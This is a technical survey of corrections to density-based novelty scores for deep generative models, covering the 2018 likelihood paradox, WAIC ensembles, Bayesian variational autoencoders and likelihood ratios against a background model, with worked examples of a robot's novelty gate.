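# Corrections to density-based novelty scores: likelihood ratios, typicality tests, complexity adjustment and generative ensembles

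## Density as a novelty score and the failure found in 2018

Novelty detection means recognising when an input differs from a system's training data. One old method fits a probability distribution to the training data and treats a new input as unfamiliar if it has a low density under that distribution. Deep generative models, neural networks that learn such distributions for images, sound or text, seemed to make the method practical for complicated inputs. In 2018 several research groups found that these models often give some kinds of unfamiliar image a higher density than their own training images. Within a year, researchers had proposed four corrections: combining an ensemble of models, dividing by the likelihood under a second model, testing whether an input is typical, and subtracting a measure of its complexity.

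Novelty scores matter most for systems that act. Suppose a neural network turns camera images into steering commands for a warehouse robot, and all its training images came from one dry, well-lit building. In a cold store with frost on the lens, the network will still output a steering command, and the command may not indicate that the image was strange. A gate is a rule that determines whether each command reaches the motors. It computes a novelty score, a number that should be higher for less familiar inputs, and lets the command through only if the score is below a threshold. Otherwise it stops the robot or calls a human. If the frosted image gets a low score, the gate lets the command through.

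A density model suits this job because it needs only normal data. In *WAIC, but Why?*, Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018) compare it with a classifier that learns to tell normal inputs from anomalies. Such a classifier needs examples of the anomalies in advance, and nobody has a representative sample of rare medical events or an adversary's inputs. A density model also covers the whole input, while a network trained for one task may ignore parts of it. Choi and colleagues imagine an image classifier that solves its task from the first pixel alone. Its confidence would stay high on any image with a plausible first pixel, whatever the rest contained.

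The use of density as a novelty score goes back to Christopher Bishop's 1994 paper *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*. At the time, the difficulty of showing that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use was holding neural networks back in industry. Bishop identified novel inputs as an important potential source of errors, described a quantitative procedure for assessing novelty, and demonstrated it on the monitoring of oil flow in pipelines that carry several fluids at once. In the modern form given by Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, the rule is to train a density model $p(x;\theta)$ on the same inputs as the predictor and to refuse to make a prediction for any $x$ whose density is sufficiently low, since the predictor probably had too few training examples in that region. A panel at a 2017 workshop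 on Bayesian inference was still suggesting this approach.

### How a model yields a likelihood

A continuous model assigns each input $x$ a density $p(x)$. The probability of a region $\Omega$ of possible inputs is the integral of the density over that region, $P(\Omega)=\int_\Omega p(x)\,dx$, so a single image has probability zero whatever its density. Researchers nonetheless call the density of an input its likelihood, and they mostly work with its logarithm.

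Training raises the average log-likelihood of the training examples, which amounts to reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between the true distribution and the model's. This objective has no term for unfamiliar images. The only reason to expect them to get low density is that the density must integrate to one, so raising it in one region means lowering it elsewhere. But this constraint applies to density multiplied by volume, so a model can still assign high density to a small region far from every training example.

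How a model arrives at a likelihood depends on its family. An autoregressive model predicts each value of an input from the values before it and multiplies the predictions:

$$p(x)=\prod_i p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

PixelCNN and its successor PixelCNN++ do this for images, and the result is exact. A normalizing flow is an invertible function $f$ that turns an image into a vector of simple noise, usually Gaussian. Its likelihood is exact too:

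$$\log p(x)=\log p_z(f(x))+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|.$$

The first term measures how probable the noise vector is, and the second, the volume term, measures how strongly $f$ stretches the space around $x$. Most of the early experiments used Glow, a flow that Kingma and Dhariwal published in 2018. A variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a code and reconstructs it, gives only a lower bound on the log-likelihood. Generative adversarial networks, another popular family of image generators, offer no usable likelihood, and Nalisnick and colleagues left them out.

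Diffusion models came later. They generate an image by removing noise in many small steps, and their training can also supply a bound. Rectified flow, a close relative that underlies image generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, learns a velocity field $v_\theta$ that carries noise to images along nearly straight paths. Rao and Moyer (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow*, compute its log-likelihood by running an image $x_1$ backwards to its noise vector $x_0$ and adding up the change in density along the way:

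$$\log p_1(x_1)=\log p_0(x_0)-\int_0^1 \mathrm{Tr}\big(\nabla_x v_\theta(x(t),t)\big)\,dt.$$

The trace costs too much to compute exactly for images, so they estimate it with two random vectors.

### Units, error rates and test images

The usual unit is bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of values in the input, so a lower value means a more probable input. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 values of eight bits each, and a model that reaches 3 bits per dimension on it could in principle compress it to three-eighths of its raw size. The unit makes large differences in likelihood look small, since a difference of one bit per dimension on such an image is a factor of $2^{3072}$.

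Testing a novelty score requires in-distribution inputs, which come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different one. At a given threshold, the false-alarm rate is the share of in-distribution inputs that the score flags, and the detection rate is the share of OOD inputs that it flags. Plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold gives a curve. The area under that curve, the AUROC, is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher novelty score than a random in-distribution one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a value near 0 means that the score ranks almost every pair the wrong way round. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) stress in *Machine Learning*, a review for particle physicists, that such a curve requires labelled data. Someone building a gate can measure false alarms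 on in-distribution data, but can measure detection only on the OOD data that people have collected.

The experiments use small public image sets. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs of 32×32 pixels in ten classes, including dogs, horses and trucks. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) holds about 99,000 colour images of the same size, showing the digits on house fronts. MNIST and FashionMNIST each hold 70,000 greyscale images of 28×28 pixels, of handwritten digits in MNIST and clothing in FashionMNIST. People can easily tell a truck from a house number or a shoe from a handwritten digit, so separating CIFAR-10 from SVHN, or FashionMNIST from MNIST, looked like an easy test.

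### The likelihood paradox

Nalisnick and colleagues trained one Glow on CIFAR-10 and another on FashionMNIST. The CIFAR-10 model averaged 3.464 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images and 2.389 on SVHN. The FashionMNIST model averaged 2.958 on its own test images and 1.833 on MNIST. Lower values mean higher probability, so both models rated the unfamiliar images *more* probable, by more than one bit per dimension. Each CIFAR-10 or SVHN image has 3,072 values, so the gap between those two sets is about 3,300 bits per image, or a factor of $2^{3300}$ between typical images. A Glow trained on SVHN itself reached 2.057 on SVHN, so the CIFAR-10 model was not very far behind it.

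Histograms showed the whole SVHN distribution shifted towards higher likelihood, so the higher average was not due to a few unusual images. SVHN also had higher likelihood than the training data under a Glow trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces. Under a Glow trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, SVHN had much higher likelihood than the training data, and CIFAR-10 and the related CIFAR-100 had modestly higher likelihood. The effect is asymmetric, since a model trained on SVHN does not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 than to SVHN. A PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder reproduced the effect on both main pairs of datasets, so it is not specific to one architecture. The finding that models often assign higher likelihood to some OOD data than to in-distribution data is called the likelihood paradox.

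Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected the volume term, one of the two parts of Glow's log-likelihood. The other part, the noise term, was slightly lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, roughly as hoped, but the volume term was much higher. They therefore built a version of Glow in which the volume term is the same for every image, and SVHN still received a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10. Stopping training earlier would not have helped, because SVHN's likelihood stayed above CIFAR-10's throughout training of the original Glow. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows changed almost nothing. Of all the images tested on the CIFAR-10 model, those of a single constant colour received the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

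Two other groups reported the effect at about the same time. Choi and colleagues found it with Glow on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and also with models trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST. Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Dietterich found it with PixelCNN++ in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018). With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and SVHN as the unfamiliar data, the plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.158. A threshold set to detect 95% of the SVHN images would have raised a false alarm on 98.8% of the CIFAR-10 images.

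In the same experiments, plain likelihood did separate Gaussian noise from CIFAR-10 perfectly and images of blobs nearly perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.932. Its average over eight unfamiliar sets was 0.658. For word-level language models trained on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, the average was 0.812. Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed fine-tuning the model on a large, varied set of outliers so that it learned to give them lower likelihood. This raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.158 to 0.758, but detecting 95% of the house numbers still meant falsely flagging 86.9% of the familiar images. The method also loses part of density's appeal because it requires someone to supply outliers.

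### The argument from means and variances

Nalisnick and colleagues offered an explanation that fits in a few lines. Call the distribution of the training data $p^*$ and that of the unfamiliar data $q$. The question is when the average of $\log p(x)$ is higher under $q$ than under $p^*$. Expand $\log p$ to second order around a point $x_0$, and suppose that both data sets have their mean at $x_0$. The linear terms then drop out and leave

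$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)]\approx\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Tr}\big\{\nabla^2_{x_0}\log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q-\Sigma_{p^*})\big\},$$

where $\Sigma_q$ and $\Sigma_{p^*}$ are the covariance matrices of the two data sets. If the log-likelihood falls away from $x_0$ on all sides like a dome, its second derivatives are negative, and the difference is positive when $q$ is less spread out than $p^*$. Tightly clustered data lie nearer the top of the dome.

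For the constant-volume Glow with Gaussian noise, the expression reduces to a comparison of pixel variances in the three colour channels, each with a non-negative weight. Summed over the 1,024 pixel positions, the variances are 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10 and 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN. Because SVHN has the smaller variance in every channel, the formula predicts a higher density for SVHN whatever the weights are, and more training cannot reverse this. The assumption of equal means is roughly correct, since the means differ by less than 38 in every dimension on the 0 to 255 scale. With similar means and smaller variances, SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, as Nalisnick and colleagues put it.

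The argument's predictions were correct. ImageNet has the largest variance of the colour datasets compared, so a model trained on it should assign higher likelihoods to SVHN and both CIFAR sets than to ImageNet itself, and it did. Greying an image pulls its pixel values towards the middle and shrinks the variance, and greyed versions of CIFAR-10 and SVHN did get higher likelihoods. However, the derivation is local and covers only average likelihoods, and the paper describes the approximation as crude. The final step, where the weights drop out, does not apply to the standard Glow model, whose volume term varies.

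Just and Ghosal (2019), in *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*, object that the variances of single pixels ignore how pixels vary together. A ball in the hole of a ring has the same centre as the ring and a smaller spread in each dimension, but the two don't touch. To show that the image sets are also separate, they trained a classifier with three hidden units on 30 summary components of each image, and it told CIFAR-10 from SVHN with over 95% accuracy on each. Even an ordinary Gaussian with a full covariance matrix, fitted to CIFAR-10, separated SVHN by likelihood alone with an AUROC of 1.0. A likely reason is that such a Gaussian gives a much lower likelihood to images that deviate in combinations of pixels that hardly vary in CIFAR-10. The general formula above accounts for this through the steep curvature in those directions, but the reduction to pixel variances leaves it out.

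So the paradox does not hold for all density models, but this is of limited help because the same simple Gaussian reached only 0.865 on FashionMNIST against MNIST. Among the flows that Just and Ghosal tried on that pair, those with higher likelihoods on familiar data were worse at detection. A small flow scored 0.918, a much larger one 0.735, and the one with the best likelihood 0.5, which is chance. Someone choosing a model for a gate would normally prefer the one with the better likelihood. Work since 2020 has added other explanations of why likelihood misranks unfamiliar data.

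### A running example

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, scored a dozen image sets with a single PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows five of them, which are enough to see what a gate would do. The log-likelihoods are negative, so values closer to zero mean more probable images. The AUROC uses CIFAR-10 training images as the familiar class.

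| Image set | Average log-likelihood (bits per dimension) | AUROC of plain likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Constant colour | −0.25 | 0.006 |
| SVHN | −1.19 | 0.083 |
| CIFAR-10 (test) | −2.21 | 0.506 |
| CelebA | −2.42 | 0.624 |
| Random noise | −8.22 | 1.000 |

If the gate stops the agent whenever the log-likelihood falls below −4, it catches the noise. It correctly passes the average CIFAR-10 test image, but it also passes the average face, house number and constant image. The constant image is the worrying case for a robot, because a failed camera might send a frame of one flat colour, and that frame would get the highest log-likelihood in the table.

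Raising the threshold does not fix the gate. A threshold of −2.3 would stop the average CelebA face, but it would also stop a great many familiar images, because the average CIFAR-10 image scores only 0.09 bits higher. Given the AUROC of 0.624, a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect about 12% of the faces if both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width. To stop the average house number, the threshold would have to rise above −1.19, more than a full bit past the average familiar image, where it would stop nearly everything the agent was trained for. Reversing the rule, so that the gate stops on *high* likelihood, catches the house numbers and flat colours but lets the noise through.

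### The effect in newer models

All these experiments used models from 2019 or earlier, and image generation has since moved to diffusion and rectified flow. Rao and Moyer were studying privacy and wanted to detect which images had been in a model's training set, but a bias towards simple images interfered. They trained a rectified flow on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images and computed log-likelihoods for held-out ones. Plain images, which compress to few bytes, got higher likelihoods than busy ones.

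They measured the bias more closely in a related quantity, the squared error between an image and the model's averaged prediction of it. On held-out images, this error had a correlation with compressed file size of 0.83 for CIFAR-10, 0.88 for SVHN and 0.78 for TinyImageNet, using a separate model trained on each data set. Each comparison stays within one data set, so none repeats the 2018 test of house numbers under a CIFAR-10 model. A model that favours simple images would presumably favour house numbers too. Rao and Moyer cite a 2023 paper by Goodier and Campbell as evidence that the bias persists in denoising diffusion models.

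## Ensembles of generative models (2018)

Choi and colleagues reported the paradox and proposed a correction in the same paper. They expected models trained on the same data to disagree about inputs unlike that data, so they penalized inputs on which the models disagreed. The method works with any model that gives an exact or approximate likelihood. In their experiments, it improved the detection of house numbers from almost none to perfect. Three later papers tested the same score and got far worse results.

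### How the score works

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train five generative models on the full training set, each from a different random initialization.
2. Compute the log-likelihood of the new input $x$ under each model.
3. Take the mean of the five values and subtract their variance.
4. Treat the input as unfamiliar if the result is low.

In symbols, with $\theta$ standing for the parameters of one trained model,

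$$\mathrm{WAIC}(x)=\mathbb{E}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)]-\mathrm{Var}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)].$$

The name comes from the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion, which Sumio Watanabe introduced in 2010 to estimate the gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new data. Strictly, the mean and variance should be taken over the posterior distribution, which weights every possible parameter setting by how plausible it is given the training data. Nobody can compute this for a large neural network, so the method approximates it with five separately trained networks.

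Disagreement between models should indicate an unfamiliar input, because training constrains a model mostly near the training data. Two networks that fit CIFAR-10 equally well have to give similar densities to ordinary photographs of horses and trucks. Their training doesn't determine the density of a house number image, so the two networks can differ there. This disagreement reflects epistemic uncertainty, the part of the uncertainty that comes from not knowing the right parameters.

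An ensemble can fail because its networks may not differ on inputs where the training data don't constrain them. Five copies of one architecture can share a bias, such as assigning high likelihoods to simple images, and so make the same mistake. In the 2018 experiments described above, averaging the likelihoods of five Glows changed almost nothing, so any large gain from WAIC has to come from the variance term.

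### The original results

Choi and colleagues used Glow for CIFAR-10, and variational autoencoders with an approximate likelihood for FashionMNIST and the card payments. They give AUROCs in percent.

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | One model | WAIC, five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 7.5 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 75.6 | 99.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet at 32×32 pixels | 93.8 | 95.6 |
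| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, mirrored | 50.1 | 50.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, upside down | 50.6 | 50.4 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 42.3 | 76.6 |
| FashionMNIST | Omniglot (handwritten characters) | 56.8 | 79.6 |
| Normal card payments | Fraudulent payments | 94.6 | 94.7 |

The SVHN result is striking, but the ensemble failed to detect mirrored or upside-down photographs. The mirrored ones hardly count as unfamiliar, since a mirrored horse is still an ordinary picture of a horse. Upside-down photographs, such as a robot might take if its camera came loose, are a fairer test. The ensemble did no better than chance on them, while ODIN, a detector built on a classifier trained on labelled images, reached 84.2.

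The ensemble was barely better than a single model at detecting card fraud. At a true-positive rate of 95%, it lowered the false-positive rate from 15.7% to 15.2%. A classifier trained on labelled fraud had a false-positive rate of 4.0%, but it had the advantage of being tested on fraud from the same source as its training fraud.

In early experiments, the autoencoders trained on FashionMNIST did badly on every unfamiliar dataset. Their reconstructions of handwritten digits were barely recognisable, yet the pixel error, which makes up most of the likelihood, was about as large as for clothing. Choi and colleagues say they fixed the problem by retraining the ensemble with a tenth of the usual weight on the term that limits how much information the code carries. They could detect the problem only because they had unfamiliar images to test on.

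They also attacked the autoencoders with images altered to have a high likelihood. A single model ranked these almost entirely the wrong way round, with an AUROC (out of 100) of 0 for MNIST and 0.1 for FashionMNIST, while WAIC reached 100 on both. This fits the idea behind the method, since an image altered to have a high likelihood under one network will not necessarily have one under the other four.

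The same idea extends to generative adversarial networks, which contain a discriminator that learns to tell real images from generated ones. The boundary a single discriminator learns depends on chance details of its training, and it may respond arbitrarily to images that are neither real nor generated. Choi and colleagues trained several discriminators and used the variance of their outputs as the novelty score. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, this raised the AUROC from 57.2 to 74.4 on CelebA and from 49.1 to 62.6 on small ImageNet images, but lowered it from 68.3 to 62.3 on SVHN. The paper's figures for FashionMNIST look better, but all eight are identical to those in its column for a different method, probably because of a copying error. The discriminators did not outperform WAIC.

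### Why it should not have worked

Choi and colleagues were puzzled that WAIC succeeded on SVHN, because a simple case implies that it should fail. They drew points from a Gaussian with the same spread in every direction, fitted ten Gaussians to resampled versions of those points, and computed WAIC at increasing distances from the centre. The score fell steadily with distance, as the plain likelihood does.

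A simplified version shows the reason. Suppose that the fitted Gaussians all have unit variance and differ only in their means, which scatter around the origin with variance $s^2$ in each of $d$ dimensions. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)]=c-\tfrac12\lVert x\rVert^2-\tfrac12 d s^2,\qquad \mathrm{Var}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)]=s^2\lVert x\rVert^2+\tfrac12 d s^4,$$

and therefore

$$\mathrm{WAIC}(x)=C-\left(\tfrac12+s^2\right)\lVert x\rVert^2,$$

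where $c$ and $C$ do not depend on $x$. The variance term makes the slope steeper but leaves the peak at the origin. In many dimensions, though, a Gaussian almost never produces a point near its centre. With 784 dimensions, nearly all samples lie in a thin shell about 28 units out, the distribution's typical set. WAIC gives its best score to a point in the middle of that shell, where familiar data never fall.

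Glow's noise vectors are supposed to follow a Gaussian, and those for SVHN lie closer to its centre than those for CIFAR-10. WAIC should therefore not have flagged SVHN as novel. Choi and colleagues also built a score that measures how far a noise vector lies from the expected shell, at a radius of about 55.4. It scored 74.4 on SVHN and only 22.9 on CelebA, far behind WAIC.

Choi and colleagues' histograms partly explain this result. The five Glows did not map images to the expected shell. The average radius ranged from 42 to 54 across CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA, and varied more between models for SVHN and CelebA than for CIFAR-10. The variance term reflected that difference. Choi and colleagues conjecture that the likelihood of an SVHN image depends heavily on a model's initialization and settings. This explanation describes their ensemble but gives no reason to expect the same from another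 five Glows.

### Attempts to repeat the results

*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) tested WAIC with five models as a baseline for its own method. With PixelCNN++ on FashionMNIST against MNIST, WAIC had an AUROC of 0.221 and plain likelihood 0.089. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, WAIC scored 0.146 and plain likelihood 0.095, but the standard error on the WAIC score was 0.089, so the small gain may be due to chance. On bacterial DNA sequences, with newly discovered groups as the unfamiliar class, WAIC scored 0.628 and plain likelihood 0.626.

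PixelCNN++ is a different kind of model from Glow, so these results don't strictly contradict the original ones. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues ran a closer test in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), computing WAIC with five Glows on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. In the original histogram, SVHN's scores were lower and more scattered than CIFAR-10's. In the new one, they either overlapped with CIFAR-10's or exceeded them, so no low threshold could separate SVHN from CIFAR-10. The two groups had used different optimizers, and only the first had stopped training early based on validation data, but Nalisnick and colleagues checked both differences and found that neither mattered. They left WAIC out of their main comparison and noted that nobody had given a rigorous argument for why it should measure whether an input fits a model.

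The third attempt used variational autoencoders, the models behind the original FashionMNIST result. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato (2019), in *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained five, and WAIC got 0.541 on FashionMNIST against MNIST, slightly below the 0.557 of plain likelihood. With SVHN as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, WAIC fell to 0.293, against 0.574 for plain likelihood. This large drop suggests that the five models disagreed more about the familiar images, the opposite of what the method assumes. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato also point out that Watanabe's criterion assumes that new data come from the same distribution as the training data, which a novelty detector has to question.

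All three groups were promoting their own methods and had little reason to tune a competing one. That might explain a weaker result, but it doesn't easily explain a fall from 100% to a score that ranks most pairs in the wrong order, especially after Nalisnick and colleagues had looked for the cause. The perfect score on SVHN is best treated as one group's result with one set of models.

### How much disagreement WAIC needs

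The variance term has to be large enough to offset the higher plain likelihood of unfamiliar images. How large that is depends on the unit used. The following arithmetic is not from any of these papers and uses the running example's averages of −1.19 bits per dimension for SVHN and −2.21 for CIFAR-10.

SVHN leads by 1.02 bits per dimension, which is about 2,170 nats per image after multiplying by 3,072 values and by $\ln 2$ (a nat is the unit of a natural logarithm). Suppose for simplicity that the variance across models is zero on CIFAR-10. If WAIC is computed in total nats, the order reverses once the variance on SVHN exceeds 2,170, which requires a standard deviation of about 47 nats, or 0.022 bits per dimension. If WAIC is computed in bits per dimension, the variance must exceed 1.02, which requires a standard deviation of about 1 bit per dimension, roughly 46 times as large.

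The two answers differ because changing the unit scales the mean by a factor and the variance by the square of that factor, so the unit determines how much weight disagreement gets. Watanabe's criterion uses natural logarithms of the full density, so the score should be computed in total nats. Computed that way, the single-colour frame in the running example would need a spread of about 0.03 bits per dimension to score below the average CIFAR-10 image. Small changes in training could plausibly produce differences of a few hundredths of a bit per dimension, which would make the score fragile.

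Choi and colleagues and Ren and colleagues both define WAIC without specifying a unit. If it is calculated in bits per dimension, the result is little more than the mean, and the paradox returns. This may explain some of the disagreement between the papers, but probably not the autoencoder result on SVHN, where WAIC differed greatly from plain likelihood and performed worse.

### Bayesian variational autoencoders

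Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato also use disagreement between models, but without the mean. They argue that a score built on unreliable likelihoods will be unreliable too, so a detector should check only whether the models agree. Their Bayesian variational autoencoder replaces the single set of weights in the decoder, the part that turns a code back into an image, with many samples from the posterior. Stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws these samples by moving through the space of weights with added noise and saving a copy after every pass through the training data. One variant samples only the decoder weights, and the other samples the encoder weights as well.

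For $M$ saved models, the score first converts the likelihoods of an input into weights that sum to one:

$$w_m=\frac{p(x\mid\theta_m)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M}p(x\mid\theta_j)},\qquad D(x)=\frac{1}{\sum_{m=1}^{M}w_m^2}.$$

If all the models give the input the same likelihood, $D$ equals $M$. If one model's likelihood is far higher than the others', $D$ is close to 1, and the detector treats the input as unfamiliar. Multiplying every likelihood by the same factor leaves $D$ unchanged, so a simple image's high likelihood under all the models does not by itself raise $D$. The score also measures how far the posterior would shift if the input were added to the training set; a familiar input would shift it only slightly.

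The weights use likelihoods, not log-likelihoods, so $D$ is sensitive to tiny differences between models. With two models, a difference of five nats in log-likelihood already brings $D$ down to about 1.01. On a 32×32 colour image, five nats is only about 0.002 bits per dimension.

In the table, the held-out classes are two kinds of clothing left out of FashionMNIST during training, averaged over five choices of pair.

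| Familiar / unfamiliar data | Plain likelihood | WAIC | Sampled decoder | Sampled decoder and encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST / MNIST | 0.557 | 0.541 | 0.904 | 0.921 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.574 | 0.293 | 0.807 | 0.814 |
| FashionMNIST / held-out classes | 0.565 | 0.446 | 0.693 | 0.683 |

The gains over plain likelihood are large in the first two rows. The second row reverses the usual test, in which CIFAR-10 is the familiar data. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato chose this direction because their autoencoders' plain likelihood did poorly in it and decently in the usual one, so the table does not show whether the method fixes the original failure in Glow. The last row is closer to the inputs a gate would receive, since a robot will more often meet a new kind of object than a completely different kind of image. In that row, even the better variant had a false-positive rate of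 54% at a true-positive rate of 80%.

Disagreement between models is useful only while they are imperfect in different ways, a limitation that Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato touch on in a footnote. Perfect density models would all assign the same density to an unfamiliar input. Disagreement should also shrink as more data constrain the parameters, so the score would become less informative as the models improve.

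Glazunov and Zarras (2022), in *Do Bayesian Variational Autoencoders Know What They Don't Know?*, compared the Monte Carlo method with two other ways of sampling the weights. Bayes by Backpropagation learns a mean and a spread for every weight, and Stochastic Weight Averaging-Gaussian fits a Gaussian to the weights that ordinary training passes through. They tested the averaged likelihood, WAIC, the disagreement score $D$ and a typicality test with each method, and report that two simple scores of their own beat all four. Their WAIC formula uses the likelihood where Choi and colleagues use its logarithm. Taken literally, that is a different score, so their WAIC results may not bear directly on the 2018 ones.

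## Likelihood ratios against a background model (from June 2019)

Ren and colleagues proposed varying the training data, rather than the random starting point as in the ensembles described above. They train one model on familiar inputs and a second, the background model, on randomly damaged copies of those inputs, then divide the first model's likelihood by the second's. Both models should predict generic features, such as a plain black background, about equally well, so the effect of those features should cancel. This should leave the effect of the patterns that the damage destroyed, which only the first model has learnt.

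The idea came from work on identifying bacteria by their DNA, for instance in the blood of a patient with sepsis. A classifier trained on known bacteria may assign a new one to a known class with high confidence. Ren and colleagues cite estimates that 60% to 80% of bacterial sequences belong to unknown bacteria. Plain likelihood detected the new ones poorly. The cause seemed to be GC-content, the percentage of letters in a sequence that are G or C, which ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria. GC-content strongly affected the likelihood, so a sequence from an unknown bacterium could get a high likelihood just because it contained a lot of G and C.

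### How the background cancels

Suppose that every position in an input $x=x_1,\dots,x_D$ belongs to one of two parts. The background part $x_B$ follows general statistics, such as GC-content or the black area around a shoe. The semantic part $x_S$ contains patterns specific to the familiar data. If the two parts arise independently, then

$$p(x)=p(x_B)\,p(x_S).$$

Nobody can observe which position belongs to which part, but the score doesn't require it. With $p_\theta$ for the main model and $p_{\theta_0}$ for the background model, the log-likelihood ratio is

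$$\mathrm{LLR}(x)=\log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta_0}(x)}=\log\frac{p_\theta(x_B)}{p_{\theta_0}(x_B)}+\log\frac{p_\theta(x_S)}{p_{\theta_0}(x_S)}.$$

The derivation assumes that the two models capture the background equally well, which makes the first term roughly zero. It also assumes that the main model is more sharply peaked on the semantic part than the background model, so the second term is large when the familiar patterns are present. A low ratio then indicates an unfamiliar input.

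For an autoregressive model, the log-likelihood is already a sum over positions, and the background positions drop out of it one by one:

$$\mathrm{LLR}(x)\approx\sum_{d:\,x_d\in x_S}\log\frac{p_\theta(x_d\mid x_{<d})}{p_{\theta_0}(x_d\mid x_{<d})},$$

where $x_{<d}$ stands for all the values before position $d$. In practice the score adds up the terms for every position, on the expectation that the background terms are close to zero. This version doesn't need the two parts to be independent, since a sum can always be split by position. It only needs the two models to make similar predictions at background positions.

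To train the background model, Ren and colleagues randomly replace the value at each position of each training input with probability $\mu$, using another DNA letter or one of the 256 pixel values. They then train the same architecture on the result. Optionally, they add a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large weights, which also keeps the model from memorising detail. They report that noise rates of 0.1 to 0.2 worked well in most of their experiments. The rate has to be high enough to break up the patterns but low enough to preserve the general statistics. If every substitution changes the letter, a four-letter pattern has only a 41% chance of staying intact at a rate of 0.2, while a GC-content of 70% falls only to about 65%. Scoring an input takes twice as long as with a single model.

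### A DNA string by hand

Take an invented bacterium whose DNA is 80% G and C, so that G and C each have a probability of 0.4 and A and T each have 0.1. Its DNA also contains the pattern ATTA. After the letters AT, the main model gives another T a probability of 0.8, and after ATT it gives A a probability of 0.8. Noise has broken most copies of the pattern in the background model's training data, so suppose that the background model gives each of these two letters only 0.2. For the familiar string CGATTAGC, the predictions are:

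| Letter | C | G | A | T | T | A | G | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Background model | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Ratio | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Multiplying along the rows gives a likelihood of about 0.000164 under the main model and 0.0000102 under the background model. The ratio is 16, and its natural logarithm is 2.77.

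The string GCGCCGGC comes from a different bacterium that lacks the pattern. Its likelihood is $0.4^8$, or about 0.000655, under both models. Under plain likelihood, this unfamiliar string is four times as probable as the familiar one, purely because of its GC-content. Its log-ratio is zero, which is correctly below 2.77.

A third string, CGATCGGC, starts the pattern and then breaks it. If each model spreads its remaining probability evenly over the other three letters, the main model gives the C after AT a probability of 0.067 and the background model gives it 0.267, so the log-ratio is −1.39. A broken pattern therefore lowers an input's score. An input without any familiar pattern scores about zero, so the threshold has to be above zero to flag both kinds of input.

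### The experiments

Ren and colleagues modeled images with PixelCNN++ and DNA with an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a sequence one element at a time. The table gives the average AUROC over ten training runs, with the reported spread in brackets.

| Familiar / unfamiliar data | Plain likelihood | Ratio, noise only | Ratio, noise and weight penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST / MNIST | 0.089 (0.002) | 0.973 (0.031) | 0.994 (0.001) |
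| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.095 (0.003) | 0.931 (0.032) | 0.930 (0.042) |
| Known / newly discovered bacteria | 0.626 (0.001) | 0.732 (0.015) | 0.755 (0.005) |

The bracketed figures are probably standard deviations, although the paper calls them standard errors. For the last column on SVHN, it also gives a false-positive rate of 0.066 at a true-positive rate of 80%, with a spread of 0.123. Ten rates between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.066 cannot have a standard error above about 0.083. Even if 0.123 is a standard deviation, at least one of the ten runs must have had a false-positive rate above 25%, and someone who trains a single pair of models for a gate could get that run.

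The ratio behaved much the same on the image sets as in the DNA example. MNIST digits had log-ratios close to zero, and most clothing images had positive ones. The share of black pixels in an image was the counterpart of GC-content, and its correlation with plain likelihood was 0.85. Pixel maps showed that black background pixels made up most of the likelihood, while the ratio came mainly from pixels on the clothing or digit. The clothing images with the lowest ratios were rare designs such as striped dresses and sandals with high ropes. A gate would raise its first false alarms on these images, because they are familiar data.

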